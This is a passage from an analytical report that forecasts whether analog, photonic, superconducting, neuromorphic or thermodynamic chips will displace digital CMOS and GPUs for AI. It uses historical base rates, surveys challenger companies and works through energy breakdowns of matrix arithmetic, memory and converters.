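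The inclusion rules would have excluded CMOS because it was silicon digital logic and its makers were selling it for watches rather than proposing that it take over mainframes. The rule about stated aims removes many paper proposals, but also cheap products that later grow into larger markets. A forecaster should therefore keep a second list of hardware that already sells in neighbouring markets and is improving faster than the incumbent.

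Much of the hardware on that second list will be digital CMOS. Today's GPUs could lose most of the AI market to another kind of digital chip without any challenger to that technology succeeding.

### Which traits separate the successes from the failures

The counts below are judgements made with the outcomes known, so a second coder should repeat them.

| Trait | Six successes | Twelve failures |
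|---|---|---|
| At least ten times as fast as the incumbent at entry | 1 | At least 1, in the laboratory |
| Ran existing software | About 4 | At least 1 |
| Had a paying market outside mainstream computing | 6 | About 6 |
| Existing factories could make it | 5 | 1 clearly, up to 4 |
| Switch had gain and isolated its input from its output | 6 | Up to 6 |
| Kept improving faster than the incumbent | 6 | None |

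A large initial advantage is a poor predictor of whether new hardware will replace old. Etiemble argues that a new technology needs to improve performance at least tenfold, but of the technologies that succeeded, only GPUs clearly did so when introduced, and CMOS was slower than its rival. IBM's Josephson team ran a signal path with a cycle about 16 times as fast as that of the company's mainframe, yet Josephson technology didn't replace silicon. Fowler proposes a lower standard, that a replacement for silicon must be as good in most properties and distinctly better in at least one. In 1970, CMOS met that standard for watches but not for mainframes.

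Software compatibility sometimes helped new hardware replace old. IBM's CMOS mainframes, for example, could run programs written for the System/360 of 1964. But clusters and GPUs succeeded even though programmers had to rewrite code for them, and the parametron failed even though Japan's first parametron computer could run an American program library.

Every success had **a paying first market**, but so did about half the failures, including Gunn devices and gallium arsenide. The successes may differ in that their first customers paid for improvements computers could also use. Watch buyers paid for better CMOS logic, whereas better phone amplifiers did little for gallium arsenide logic. This explanation fits the cases well, but it comes from looking at the outcomes, so it deserves less confidence than a trait chosen beforehand.

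The successes and failures differ more clearly in whether existing factories could make them. Chip factories that already made other products could make all of the six successes except the transistor. Among the failures, this was clearly true only of Intel's analog neural chip. It was partly true of tunnel diodes, nanotubes and memristors, because each could share some equipment or processes with ordinary semiconductors.

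Every attempt with a **weak switch** has failed so far. Rymaszewski and colleagues explain that parametric amplifiers, which IBM studied as a rival to the transistor, had the same isolation problem as tunnel diodes. This is a reason to list a weak switch among the parametron's causes of failure, which would bring the number of attempts with this problem to six. A good switch isn't enough, however, since gallium arsenide transistors had one and still failed.

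**Faster improvement** separates the groups perfectly, but partly by definition, because a technology that starts behind can only overtake by improving faster. It is useful in a forecast only if it can be measured in advance. For CMOS it could, because engineers knew by 1979 that shrinking would overheat bipolar chips. Josephson logic also showed an early warning sign, since its memory cells needed loops that finer printing couldn't shrink. A forecaster can check whether a new device gains more from each round of shrinking, or from some other steady source of improvement, than the chips it has to beat.

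### Do changes within silicon count?

Most of these successes were changes from one kind of silicon chip to another. CMOS used the same wafers and much of the same equipment as bipolar logic, and both were digital. GPUs were made in the same kind of factory as CPUs. A sceptic can fairly object that these cases show only that one silicon technology can replace another, and have little bearing on hardware that computes with light or superconductors.

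The transistor is the one success that needed a new manufacturing base. Adding it to the twelve failures gives one success in thirteen, which raises the Jeffreys estimate from 3.8% to about 11% (1.5/14). But vacuum tubes were a much weaker incumbent than CMOS is now, because they burned out, ran hot and had little room to shrink.

Several of today's challengers, including most analog and photonic designs, also come from silicon fabs. Five of the twelve earlier attempts were hard to make, and using an established fab reduces that risk. It helps less with weak switches or the incumbent's progress. Intel's analog neural chip came from a silicon fab and still failed, partly because of its limited accuracy. Sharing a fab also gives a challenger no manufacturing lead over GPUs, because GPU makers benefit from the same improvements.

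A challenger made in a silicon fab therefore belongs partly in each reference class, so the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Weighting the two classes

A list made up only of successes has a success rate of 100%, just as Landauer's list of abandoned schemes has a rate of zero. The class of changes within silicon needs its failures too, and at least three are easy to find:

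- Integrated injection logic was a very dense kind of bipolar circuit. Ning recalls that many companies rushed to develop chips with it after 1972, but CMOS later overtook it.
- Silicon on sapphire made CMOS faster, but the sapphire was expensive and RCA never put the chips into full production, according to EEJournal.
- BiCMOS, the mixture of bipolar and CMOS that Hitachi used, was costly because it required two processes. Etiemble notes that designers stopped needing it for digital circuits once MOS transistors could drive enough gates by themselves. It may count as a partial displacement.

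Without transistors and semiconductor memory, the class has four successes and three failures, for a Jeffreys estimate of 4.5/8, or 56%. That is almost certainly too high, because people forget minor silicon projects. If historians found ten more failures, the estimate would fall to 4.5/18, or 25%.

The simplest way to combine the two classes is a weighted average:

chance of displacement = w × (rate within silicon) + (1 − w) × (rate for challengers)

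Here w is the weight on changes within silicon. It represents how far the challenger resembles CMOS in 1970, rather than Josephson logic, in the ways that decided the outcome. With the earlier base rate of 4% for challengers, the results are:

| Weight on changes within silicon | If their success rate is 25% | If their success rate is 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% |
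| 40% | 12% | 25% |

The forecaster can choose the weight by asking whether existing fabs can make the device, whether its circuits correct small errors as digital gates do, and whether it is likely to improve faster than GPUs. A superconducting chip that needs its own niobium production line and is hard to shrink should get a weight close to zero, even though it is digital. An analog or photonic chip from a silicon fab might get 10% to 20%, because existing fabs can make it but its circuits don't correct small errors. A new digital accelerator, which wouldn't count as a challenger, would get nearly 100%.

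At the more cautious 25% rate, an analog or photonic challenger has a 6% to 8% chance of eventually displacing digital CMOS, and a superconducting one has about a 4% chance. These estimates have no time limit, and the weights used to calculate them are judgements.

Pooling all the cases would set the weight implicitly, according to how many cases come from each class. Four successes in nineteen cases give a Jeffreys estimate of 22.5%, with an implied weight of 37% on changes within silicon because seven of the nineteen cases are of that kind. Finding more failures of either kind would change the weight without providing any information about the challenger.

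Evidence that affects the weight can't count again later in the forecast. For example, if a forecaster raises the weight because a photonic chip comes from a silicon fab, the same fact can't justify another increase.

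## How far today's alternative chips have got

The alternative AI chips under development since about 2015 each supply at most a trace of the world's AI computing. All five families have working hardware, but no company covered here has published a measurement showing its complete system beating a current data-centre GPU at running a large language model. Most of the big gains they advertise are projections or cover only the part of the chip that multiplies.

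The details about IBM, Rain AI, Extropic and the photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic companies are mostly well-known facts from 2025 or earlier. Some of those companies may have changed their plans since.

### What an efficiency figure covers

Chip companies usually express efficiency in TOPS per watt, meaning trillions of operations per second for each watt of power. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The figure depends heavily on how much of the machine it covers.

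EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton, makes an analog chip called the EN100. It stores charge on small capacitors, whereas many analog designs pass currents through memory cells. A capacitor's value depends on its shape, which ordinary chip factories control precisely. The company's chief executive, Naveen Verma, cites 150 TOPS per watt for the matrix multiplication alone, according to Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*. EnCharge AI's product page, *EN100*, lists up to 40 TOPS per watt for the processor cores at 8-bit precision. The complete card is rated at 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or 24 TOPS per watt. Memory, control circuits and data movement account for much of the drop from 150 to 24.

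Even 24 may overstate what the card achieves when it runs a language model. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read every weight in the model. Peddie calculates that a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights needs about 7 gigabytes per token. The card's memory delivers 68 gigabytes per second, so the card can't produce more than about 10 tokens per second. That takes roughly 0.14 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what the card is rated for.

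For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU announced in 2024, is rated at about 4,500 TOPS at 8 bits, reads 8,000 gigabytes per second from memory and uses 1,000 watts.

| Rated figure | EnCharge EN100 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TOPS per watt | 24 | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt (gigabytes per second) | 8.2 | 8.0 |

On paper, the analog card does about five times as much arithmetic per watt, if its 200 TOPS are also 8-bit operations, which EnCharge hasn't stated. This advantage almost disappears when generating text for one user at a time, because memory limits speed. Image recognition would suit the card better because it reuses each weight many times. EnCharge claims up to 20 times the performance per watt of competing products but, as Peddie points out, doesn't say for which workload.

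Mythic, an American company whose chips multiply inside flash memory, advertises 120 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt and a hundredfold advantage over GPUs "at system level" in *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the company puts the energy of a single multiply-accumulate at 17 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule). A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so this works out to 118 TOPS per watt, almost exactly the advertised number. Either both figures include the energy used by the rest of the chip, or neither does.

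Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says analog hardware can handle about 95% of the problem and needs a digital partner for the rest (Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*). Suppose the same split applies to energy. If the analog part uses a hundredth of the energy and the digital part doesn't improve, the total falls to:

0.95/100 + 0.05 ≈ 0.06

That is a 17-fold saving. A hundredfold saving would require the digital part to become far more efficient too, which is presumably why Ozcelik stresses the choice of partner.

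### Analog chips in the laboratory

The most complete published test of an analog AI chip is still IBM's from 2023. The chip stored weights in 35 million cells of phase-change memory, which is made of a material whose resistance depends on how it has cooled. IBM spread a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights over five chips and got nearly the accuracy of the digital version. The chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, although equipment outside it did some of the digital work. The model was tiny compared with today's large language models, which have billions of weights or more.

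TetraMem, a Californian company, uses resistive memory, a relative of HP's memristors. In October 2026 it sent a finished 12-nanometre chip design for manufacture. The chip will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights and is meant to reach 50 to 80 TOPS per watt, according to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026). Its 22-nanometre predecessor has passed tests in silicon. TetraMem also built an experimental memristor chip with SK hynix, the Korean memory maker, and the University of Southern California. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, judged the chip's efficiency promising but wrote that the team had not demonstrated its full potential.

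Analog arithmetic has usually been too imprecise for scientific work. A Peking University team attacked that problem in Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*. Their chip solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known grid of numbers and x is the unknown list. An analog circuit first finds a rough answer. The system then works out how far Ax still is from b, solves for that error, and adds the correction:

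new x = old x + (rough inverse of A) × (b − A × old x)

Each round shrinks the error. Zhang (2025) reports in *首次!突破世纪难题!我国成功研制出新型芯片*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the error after ten rounds was about one part in ten million, equivalent to 24-bit precision.

The team demonstrated this on 16 × 16 grids. The widely reported 1,000-fold speed-up over leading digital processors applies to 128 × 128 grids, which have 64 times as many entries. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* identifies those processors as Nvidia's H100 and AMD's Vega 20. The South China Morning Post reports that the speed-up depends on future improvements. The main test problem was separating signals in wireless networks with many antennas. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices and rarely need to solve equations like these, so the work is better evidence that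 analog circuits can be precise than that they can run AI cheaply.

### Unconventional AI's oscillators

Naveen Rao, who leads Unconventional AI, wants to cut the energy AI uses by a factor of about 1,000, the most ambitious goal in the analog family. He earlier sold the chip start-up Nervana to Intel. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion.

In June 2026 the company released Un-0, a set of six image generators. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) compares their working parts to metronomes on a shared table, which influence one another through the surface until they tick together or in opposition. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in its cycle, which changes according to:

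dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is oscillator i's natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. Training adjusts these numbers so that the oscillators settle into a pattern that the system can read out as a picture. In a physical version, circuits would follow the equation without a processor calculating each step.

Deutscher (2026) explains in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* that Un-0's oscillators, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the model, were simulated on conventional computers. The company had no physical chip at the time, and The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* calls the thousandfold saving a theoretical projection. The company's post nevertheless says Un-0 "validates" that AI can run more efficiently on physical hardware. Researchers can use a simulation to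 show that oscillators can generate images, but they can't measure a circuit's energy use until it is built.

Un-0 generates images of respectable quality. On 64 × 64-pixel pictures from the ImageNet collection, it scored 6.74 on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. Unconventional AI says this matches the scores of leading conventional methods when they were first published. Press reports have compared Un-0 with current image generators, which is a stronger claim.

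Building the circuits may be harder than simulating them. The company says the model's main learned values are the couplings between all pairs of oscillators, and 16,384 oscillators have about 268 million couplings. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), a Stanford study of similar systems, found that practical hardware needs sparse connections and low precision. Wang's design links each oscillator only to its neighbours and uses 4-bit values. It would use an estimated 23 microjoules per image, about a hundredth of the digital figure, but the tests used small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Nobody has yet shown that a chip with so few connections could match Un-0's pictures.

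By October 2026, Unconventional AI had made a first test chip and nearly finished a second, according to *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (Nellis, 2026). Rao had expected three years of research before reaching the product stage and credits AI tools for the faster pace. Buying NeuReality brings in about 40 people with experience of delivering finished chips. Unconventional AI hasn't published any energy measurements from its test chips.

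### Photonic chips

Lightmatter, founded in 2017, has the strongest measured result for photonic computing. In April 2025 the company reported in *Nature* that its package of six chips ran standard image-recognition, language and game-playing networks with accuracy close to that of digital hardware. The package performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and used 78 watts of electrical power plus 1.6 watts of light.

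That comes to about 0.8 TOPS per watt. The B200 is rated at about 2.25 at 16 bits, so the best photonic system was less than half as efficient as a GPU already on the market. The comparison is a little unfair to the photonic system, because the GPU's figure is a theoretical peak and its transistors are newer. But it shows how far converters, memory and control electronics can leave a working system short of what light could do in principle.

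Lightelligence, another company with MIT roots, described its accelerator in the same issue. The device multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix and contains more than 16,000 optical components. A calculation can take as little as 3 nanoseconds. The researchers used it on optimisation problems, where a short delay is valuable because each step must wait for the last. Large neural networks gain less from the short delay because they can do many calculations in parallel.

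Chinese university groups have reported much higher efficiencies for laboratory photonic chips. Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip (2023) combined optical and analog electronic processing and achieved 74,800 TOPS per watt. In one test, it sorted ImageNet pictures into three categories with 82% accuracy. Much of the optical part is a fixed pattern that light passes through, and the efficiency figure counts everything the pattern does to the light as operations. Because the pattern is fixed, the chip can't load a new model the way a GPU can.

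Tsinghua's Taichi (2024) is more flexible. It reached 160 TOPS per watt and recognised 1,623 kinds of handwritten character with about 92% accuracy. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, made an optical image generator that produces a picture in a single pass of light, though a digital network still has to prepare the input. Digital diffusion models often need hundreds or thousands of steps to produce an image, according to Optics & Photonics News.

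Two companies are still trying to sell optical processors. Q.ANT, a German firm that makes lithium niobate chips, installed a server at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in 2025. Q.ANT projects energy savings of up to 30 times. Neurophos, an American firm, raised $110 million in January 2026 to develop optical modulators far smaller than the usual ones, and plans to begin production in 2028. Smaller modulators would address one of the main weaknesses of optical chips, but Neurophos hasn't shown a complete processor.

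### Superconducting, neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips

Superconducting logic has made little visible progress towards AI. In 2021 a team at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor whose switches descend from Goto's parametron. It had more than 20,000 Josephson junctions, about as many as the Japanese multichip computer had three decades earlier. The team estimated that the technology could be about 80 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips, even after allowing for refrigeration. They based this estimate on the energy of the switches and a model of the cooling, not on running the same program on both.

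The Belgian research centre imec has made wires, junctions and capacitors with the kind of equipment used in modern silicon factories. It has also modelled a shoebox-sized AI computer with the computing power of a large data-centre system, but hasn't built one. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, launched in June 2025 with $23 million. It projected 25 times the performance per watt of existing chips, after counting the power used for cooling, and planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026.

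Neuromorphic hardware is much closer to ordinary products. Intel's Hala Point system, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel reports an efficiency of more than 15 TOPS per watt at 8-bit precision on conventional neural networks. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it had up to three times the speed and half the energy use of other small language models on a low-power GPU. Because the two machines ran different models, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the chip from that of the model.

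Loihi 2 is a digital CMOS chip, as are SpiNNaker 2, a machine from Dresden built out of many small Arm processors, and Akida, from the Australian company BrainChip. If any of these took over AI inference, digital CMOS would still be doing the computing, so they would not count as challengers to it. The same is true of chips from d-Matrix, which raised $275 million in late 2025 for digital computing inside memory. Analog neuromorphic chips, such as BrainScaleS at Heidelberg University, are mainly research tools.

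BrainChip's sales show how slowly a new style of computing can spread, even without manufacturing problems. The company first licensed its design years ago, yet its 2024 revenue was less than half a million US dollars.

Thermodynamic computing has produced the least hardware. Normal Computing, founded in 2022, built a circuit board with eight noisy cells and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices. It has since sent a prototype chip for manufacture. In March 2026 it raised $50 million, but *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the money will mainly expand its chip-design software, which more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies already use. Extropic, its best-known rival, showed a small test chip in October 2025. The company's claim of using 10,000 times less energy than a GPU comes from simulations of a larger chip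 generating simple pictures of clothing.

### Measured and projected gains

The table lists the most complete test in each family, which is often not the one with the most impressive number.

| Family | Most complete measured result | Workload and precision | Baseline | What researchers tested | Gains still projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | IBM: up to 12.4 TOPS per watt | Speech recognition; analog weights | Accuracy of the digital version | Five chips, with some outside processing | EnCharge: 20 times; Unconventional AI: 1,000 times |
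| Photonic | Lightmatter: 65.5 TOPS at about 80 watts | Image, language and game networks; 16-bit format | Accuracy of the digital version | Package of six chips | Q.ANT: 30 times |
| Superconducting | Yokohama: working processor | Test instructions; 4-bit | Energy of silicon chips, by estimate | Chip | Snowcap: 25 times |
| Neuromorphic (digital) | Loihi 2: up to 3 times the speed, half the energy | Small language model; low precision | Different models on a low-power GPU | Chip, preliminary | None as specific |
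| Thermodynamic | Normal Computing: correct samples and inverses | 8 × 8 matrices; analog | The exact answer | Circuit board | Extropic: 10,000 times |

The least developed hardware has the largest projected gains. One would expect this if engineers discover most of the overhead only when they build a full system, as EnCharge's three efficiency figures suggest. The expected advantage of IBM's Josephson computer shrank in the same way.

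A forecaster should also check what the hardware was compared with. The analog and photonic tests above show that it gives nearly the right answers, which earlier attempts often couldn't do, but they don't show that it costs less or uses less energy than a GPU on the same workload.

### What has happened to the companies

The cohort below consists of fifteen companies that have worked on non-digital or superconducting chips for AI. All date from 2015 or later except Mythic, which started in 2012 but raised most of its money afterwards.

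| Company | Founded or launched | Original approach | Latest known position | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic | 2012 | Analog, in flash memory | Restarted in 2023; added digital processors in 2026 | Open |
| Rain AI | 2017 | Analog, in resistive memory | Switched to digital designs; sought a buyer in 2025 | Abandonment |
| TetraMem | 2018 | Analog, in resistive memory | Awaiting its 12-nanometre chip | Open |
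| EnCharge AI | 2022 | Analog, with capacitors | Product announced, no reported shipments | Open |
| Unconventional AI | 2025 | Analog oscillators | First test chip made | Open |
| LightOn | 2016 | Optical co-processor | Sells AI software | Abandonment |
| Lightmatter | 2017 | Photonic accelerator | Mainly sells optical links | Absorption |
| Lightelligence | 2017 | Photonic accelerator | Sells optical links as well as computing hardware | Absorption |
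| Q.ANT | 2018 | Photonic processor | Early servers installed | Open |
| Celestial AI | 2020 | Photonic accelerator | Moved to optical links; Marvell agreed to buy it in 2025 | Absorption |
| Neurophos | 2020 | Photonic processor | Developing its first product | Open |
| Salience Labs | 2021 | Photonic processor | Moved to optical switches | Absorption |
| Extropic | 2022 | Thermodynamic | Small test chip | Open |
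| Normal Computing | 2022 | Thermodynamic | Prototype chip; sells design software | Open |
| Snowcap Compute | 2025 | Superconducting | Developing its first chip | Open |

Nine of the fifteen are still open. Four have moved at least partly into optical links, and two have abandoned their original approach. None has come near a tenth of new AI capacity.

The 60% survival rate reflects the companies' ages more than their prospects. All five that started in 2022 or later are still open, compared with four of the ten older ones. The list also comes mostly from press coverage and funding announcements, which tend to miss small companies that closed quietly.

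Photonic companies have changed direction most often. Five of the seven now get their revenue, or hope to, mainly from something other than computing with light. Lightmatter's main product connects chips, and Marvell agreed to pay $3.25 billion for Celestial AI because of its links. Moving data is a growing cost in AI, and light has carried data well for decades, so the companies could use their existing modulators and packaging methods for this purpose. Newer firms now start with data connections. Volantis, which raised $88 million in October 2026, plans to connect AI chips to their memory with gallium arsenide lasers. Its performance figures are design goals, according to *Volantis raises $88M for a photonic memory layer built for AI inference* (Stanciuc, 2026).

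Classifying these moves as absorption is generous. The category fits because the same optical components are going into systems that still compute digitally, but some of the links haven't shipped in volume yet. A coder who treated the moves like 1980s optical logic would classify them as abandonment, since optical communication isn't computing. Lightmatter and Lightelligence could also count as open because both still publish work on photonic processors. That would raise the open share to 11 of 15, or 73%.

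Mythic's history shows why a company in trouble shouldn't be counted as a failure too soon. It had raised $165.2 million by November 2022, when, according to its vice-president of engineering, it "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue" (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*). Four months later, it announced $13 million in new funding and a new chief executive (Mythic, 2023). In late 2025, it raised another $125 million from investors including Honda and Lockheed Martin.

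In January 2026 Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors already in some 30 million vehicles. If the analog part of Mythic's hybrid design really does 95% of the operations, the system would still count as analog computing under the rule for dividing credit, so the move to a hybrid doesn't by itself count against the analog approach. But Mythic's next processor isn't due until 2027, fifteen years after the company was founded.

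The cohort's failures shouldn't be added to the record of twelve attempts as separate cases, because one attempt can include several companies. Analog, photonic, superconducting and thermodynamic computing for AI still have active programmes, so all four attempts remain open and the base rate doesn't change. The count excludes the digital neuromorphic chips.

### Comparison with past successes

Six traits helped to describe the earlier replacements, from transistors to GPUs. The entries below are judgements about each family as a whole.

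| Trait | Analog | Photonic | Superconducting | Neuromorphic (digital) | Thermodynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold advantage in a measured AI system | No | No | No | Only in some specialised tasks | No |
| Runs existing software | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Paying market outside mainstream AI | Small: defence, cars | Large for links, tiny for computing | Small: government and research | Small: sensors and research | None |
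| Existing factories can make it | Yes | Mostly | Not yet at scale | Yes | Yes, for prototypes |
| Circuits have gain and correct small errors | Only in the digital parts | Only in the digital parts | Yes, with limited gain | Yes | Partly |
| Improving faster than GPUs | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

**Analog** chips arguably most resemble CMOS before it took over mainframes. Ordinary factories can make them, and EnCharge's software accepts models written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard programming tools. Verma says the chip looks the same as a GPU to a programmer. Peddie advises software companies to test that on their own models, because converting a model to the chip's precision can affect its accuracy. CMOS first sold in watches, which needed low power, and analog companies are also pursuing customers who badly need it, including makers of drones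 and robots. EnCharge hasn't named any customers, though, so it may not have found a market like that.

Photonic chips are sold for optical links, but that market may help photonic computing as little as the market for phone amplifiers helped gallium arsenide logic. Sales of links fund better lasers, modulators and packaging, which optical processors also need. But they don't fund more energy-efficient high-precision converters, and conversion uses much of the energy in optical processors.

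The last row matters most, because every past success improved faster than the incumbent. Showing that a challenger is doing so would require measuring several generations of one design on the same workload, alongside GPUs from the same years. No company here has published such a series, though TetraMem could start one by testing its 22- and 12-nanometre chips on the same model. Analog chips may struggle to match that pace, because shrinking a capacitor or memory cell usually makes it noisier or less uniform, whereas a digital gate tolerates those errors. Until someone publishes the measurements, the earlier weight of 10% to 20% on changes within silicon can still apply to analog chips, but photonic chips belong near the bottom of that range.

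## Do AI workloads make past failures a poor guide?

Forecasts for new AI hardware should be only modestly more optimistic than the record of earlier failures suggests. People who expect new hardware to succeed give five main reasons for discounting that record: AI computation consists mostly of one operation, neural networks tolerate errors, transistor scaling has slowed, electricity is scarce, and software has become easier to move between chips. All five are at least partly true, but digital chips benefit from most of the same conditions, and backers of failed challengers made similar claims.

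A forecaster should weigh each reason by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the challenger will succeed divided by its probability if the challenger will fail. If backers made a claim equally often for successes and failures, its ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change the forecast.

### Most of the work is one operation

Earlier challengers had to replace logic that ran every kind of program, but an AI chip can specialise in matrix multiplication. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the arithmetic in deep learning goes through a GPU's matrix units. Analog and optical devices can in principle do matrix multiplication with very little energy.

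GPU designers added those units to exploit the same fact. Each processing block of Nvidia's H100 can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its matrix units, compared with 256 operations at 32 bits in its ordinary circuits. That gap has widened with every generation. A challenger therefore has to beat a digital machine that already specialises in matrix multiplication.

Cheaper multiplication also saves only the energy that multiplication uses. If f is its share of the system's energy, and a new device does the same work with 1/s of the energy, the efficiency of the whole system improves by a factor of:

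1 / (1 − f + f/s)

GPUs typically account for over 60% of a server's energy when it runs a language model, according to *TokenPowerBench* (2025). If matrix arithmetic took two-thirds of the GPUs' energy, it would take about 40% of the server's. Eliminating that 40% would make the server only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as energy-efficient.

The real share varies greatly with the task. Multiplying two large matrices is the most favourable case for a challenger. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) broke down the energy that Nvidia's B200 uses to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices at 8-bit precision. Moving data took 17.9%, and reads from the chip's main cache were the largest part of that. The other 82% includes background power as well as arithmetic, so multiplication that used no energy would make the chip at most 5.6 times as efficient. If the GPU uses 60% of the server's energy,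 the server would become at most about twice as efficient.

Generating text for one user is close to the opposite extreme. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation on an H100 and 11.68 picojoules for each bit read from memory. For every weight in the model, the chip therefore spends:

- 2 × 0.52 ≈ 1 picojoule on multiplying and adding
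- 16 × 11.68 ≈ 187 picojoules on fetching the weight

Arithmetic uses only 0.6% of the total energy, so eliminating that use would save almost nothing. The share rises when a server handles many requests together, because the server can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. On these figures, arithmetic and fetching use equal energy at about 180 simultaneous requests.

Long documents create a different problem, because to produce each new word, a language model's attention layers compare it with everything that came before, which means reading a large store of earlier results. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AMMA*, ran this step on an H100 and found that the chip drew an average of 693 watts, almost its 700-watt limit, while using less than 5% of its arithmetic capacity. In a partly modelled breakdown, they attribute 125 watts to idle power, under 200 to memory, and most of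 the remaining 370 to the on-chip network, cache and control circuits. A better multiplier would barely reduce any of these amounts.

### The cost of conversion

Converting signals on the way into and out of an analog or optical array also takes energy. One conversion at the end of a column serves all n multiplications in that column, so the energy per multiplication is roughly:

energy of one analog multiplication + (energy of one conversion) / n

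A longer column shares each conversion among more products but makes the conversion harder. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) explain in *SMART-AIMC* that a sum of n unrelated products typically varies in proportion to √n, while the circuit must accommodate a maximum proportional to n. With 512 inputs, the useful signal fills about 1/23 of the available range. The converter then needs four or five extra bits to measure the signal as finely as if it filled the range.

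In the photonic model of Zhu and colleagues, each extra bit doubles a converter's power. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives a roughly fourfold increase per bit when electrical noise is the limit. Four more bits would therefore multiply the power by roughly 16 to 256.

Converters often take up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area of analog in-memory accelerators, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025). Their share of the energy can be even higher in photonic designs. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) projects that a system with four light modulators would use 0.52 watts, including 0.512 watts for conversions. Each modulator would need 128 billion conversions a second, at 1 picojoule per conversion. The system would reach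 about 3 TOPS per watt, or about 200 if an optical converter could eliminate the conversions' energy use. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) also finds that analog-to-digital converters dominate the energy use of a photonic design for a small vision model.

Chen and colleagues give the best case for analog hardware after including these costs. They modelled one block of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, as it reads a prompt of 2,048 tokens. With nearly digital accuracy, the analog version used about a seventh of the energy of a digital one for the layers that multiply by fixed weights. But attention and various smaller operations stayed digital in both versions. From the paper's figures, the energy for the whole block works out as follows:

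- digital: 342 millijoules for the fixed-weight layers + 55 for the rest = about 398
- analog: 49 millijoules for the fixed-weight layers + 55 for the rest = about 104

The advantage shrinks from sevenfold to 3.8-fold. Verma is also EnCharge AI's chief executive. The digital baseline is a modelled 28-nanometre design, and the paper doesn't claim that it matches a commercial chip. The analog version's overall efficiency is about 8.6 TOPS per watt, roughly twice the B200's rating of 4.5. A newer manufacturing process could improve the analog chip's digital parts, but a working chip would probably also have overheads that the model omits.

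| Task | Energy share of the matrix work | Gain if that work were free | Gain if it used a seventh of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server, illustrative | 40% | 1.67 times | 1.5 times |
| Large matrix multiplication on a B200 | At most 82% | 5.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Reading a prompt, modelled 28-nanometre chip | 86% | 7.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Generating text for one user on an H100 | 0.6% | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

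These calculations may be unfair to challengers because they assume that nobody reorganises the work to suit the new hardware. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 144 A100 GPUs generating text with a large model. Doubling the speed of matrix arithmetic saved at most 6% of the energy when everything else stayed the same, but 31% once the operators could choose new batch sizes and divide the work differently. Even the larger saving makes the system only about 1.45 times as efficient.

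If analog memory held the whole model, it could also avoid fetching the weights, which would help most in the one-user case. TetraMem's planned chip stores up to 64 million weights, so a model with 7 billion would need about 110 chips. The accelerator that Chen and colleagues modelled fetches its weights from ordinary memory, as a GPU does.

Only one of the twelve past attempts, the analog neural chips of around 1990, tried to exploit AI's dependence on this one operation, and it failed. GPUs, which are digital, also exploited it and succeeded. The argument helps explain why specialised chips do well in AI, but it gives little reason to expect the next one to be non-digital.

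### When model designs change

Anyone who designs a specialised chip is also betting that models will still need the same calculations several years from now. Many early photonic processors suited image-recognition networks, whose weights stay fixed after training, but attention multiplies two sets of numbers that the model has only just calculated.

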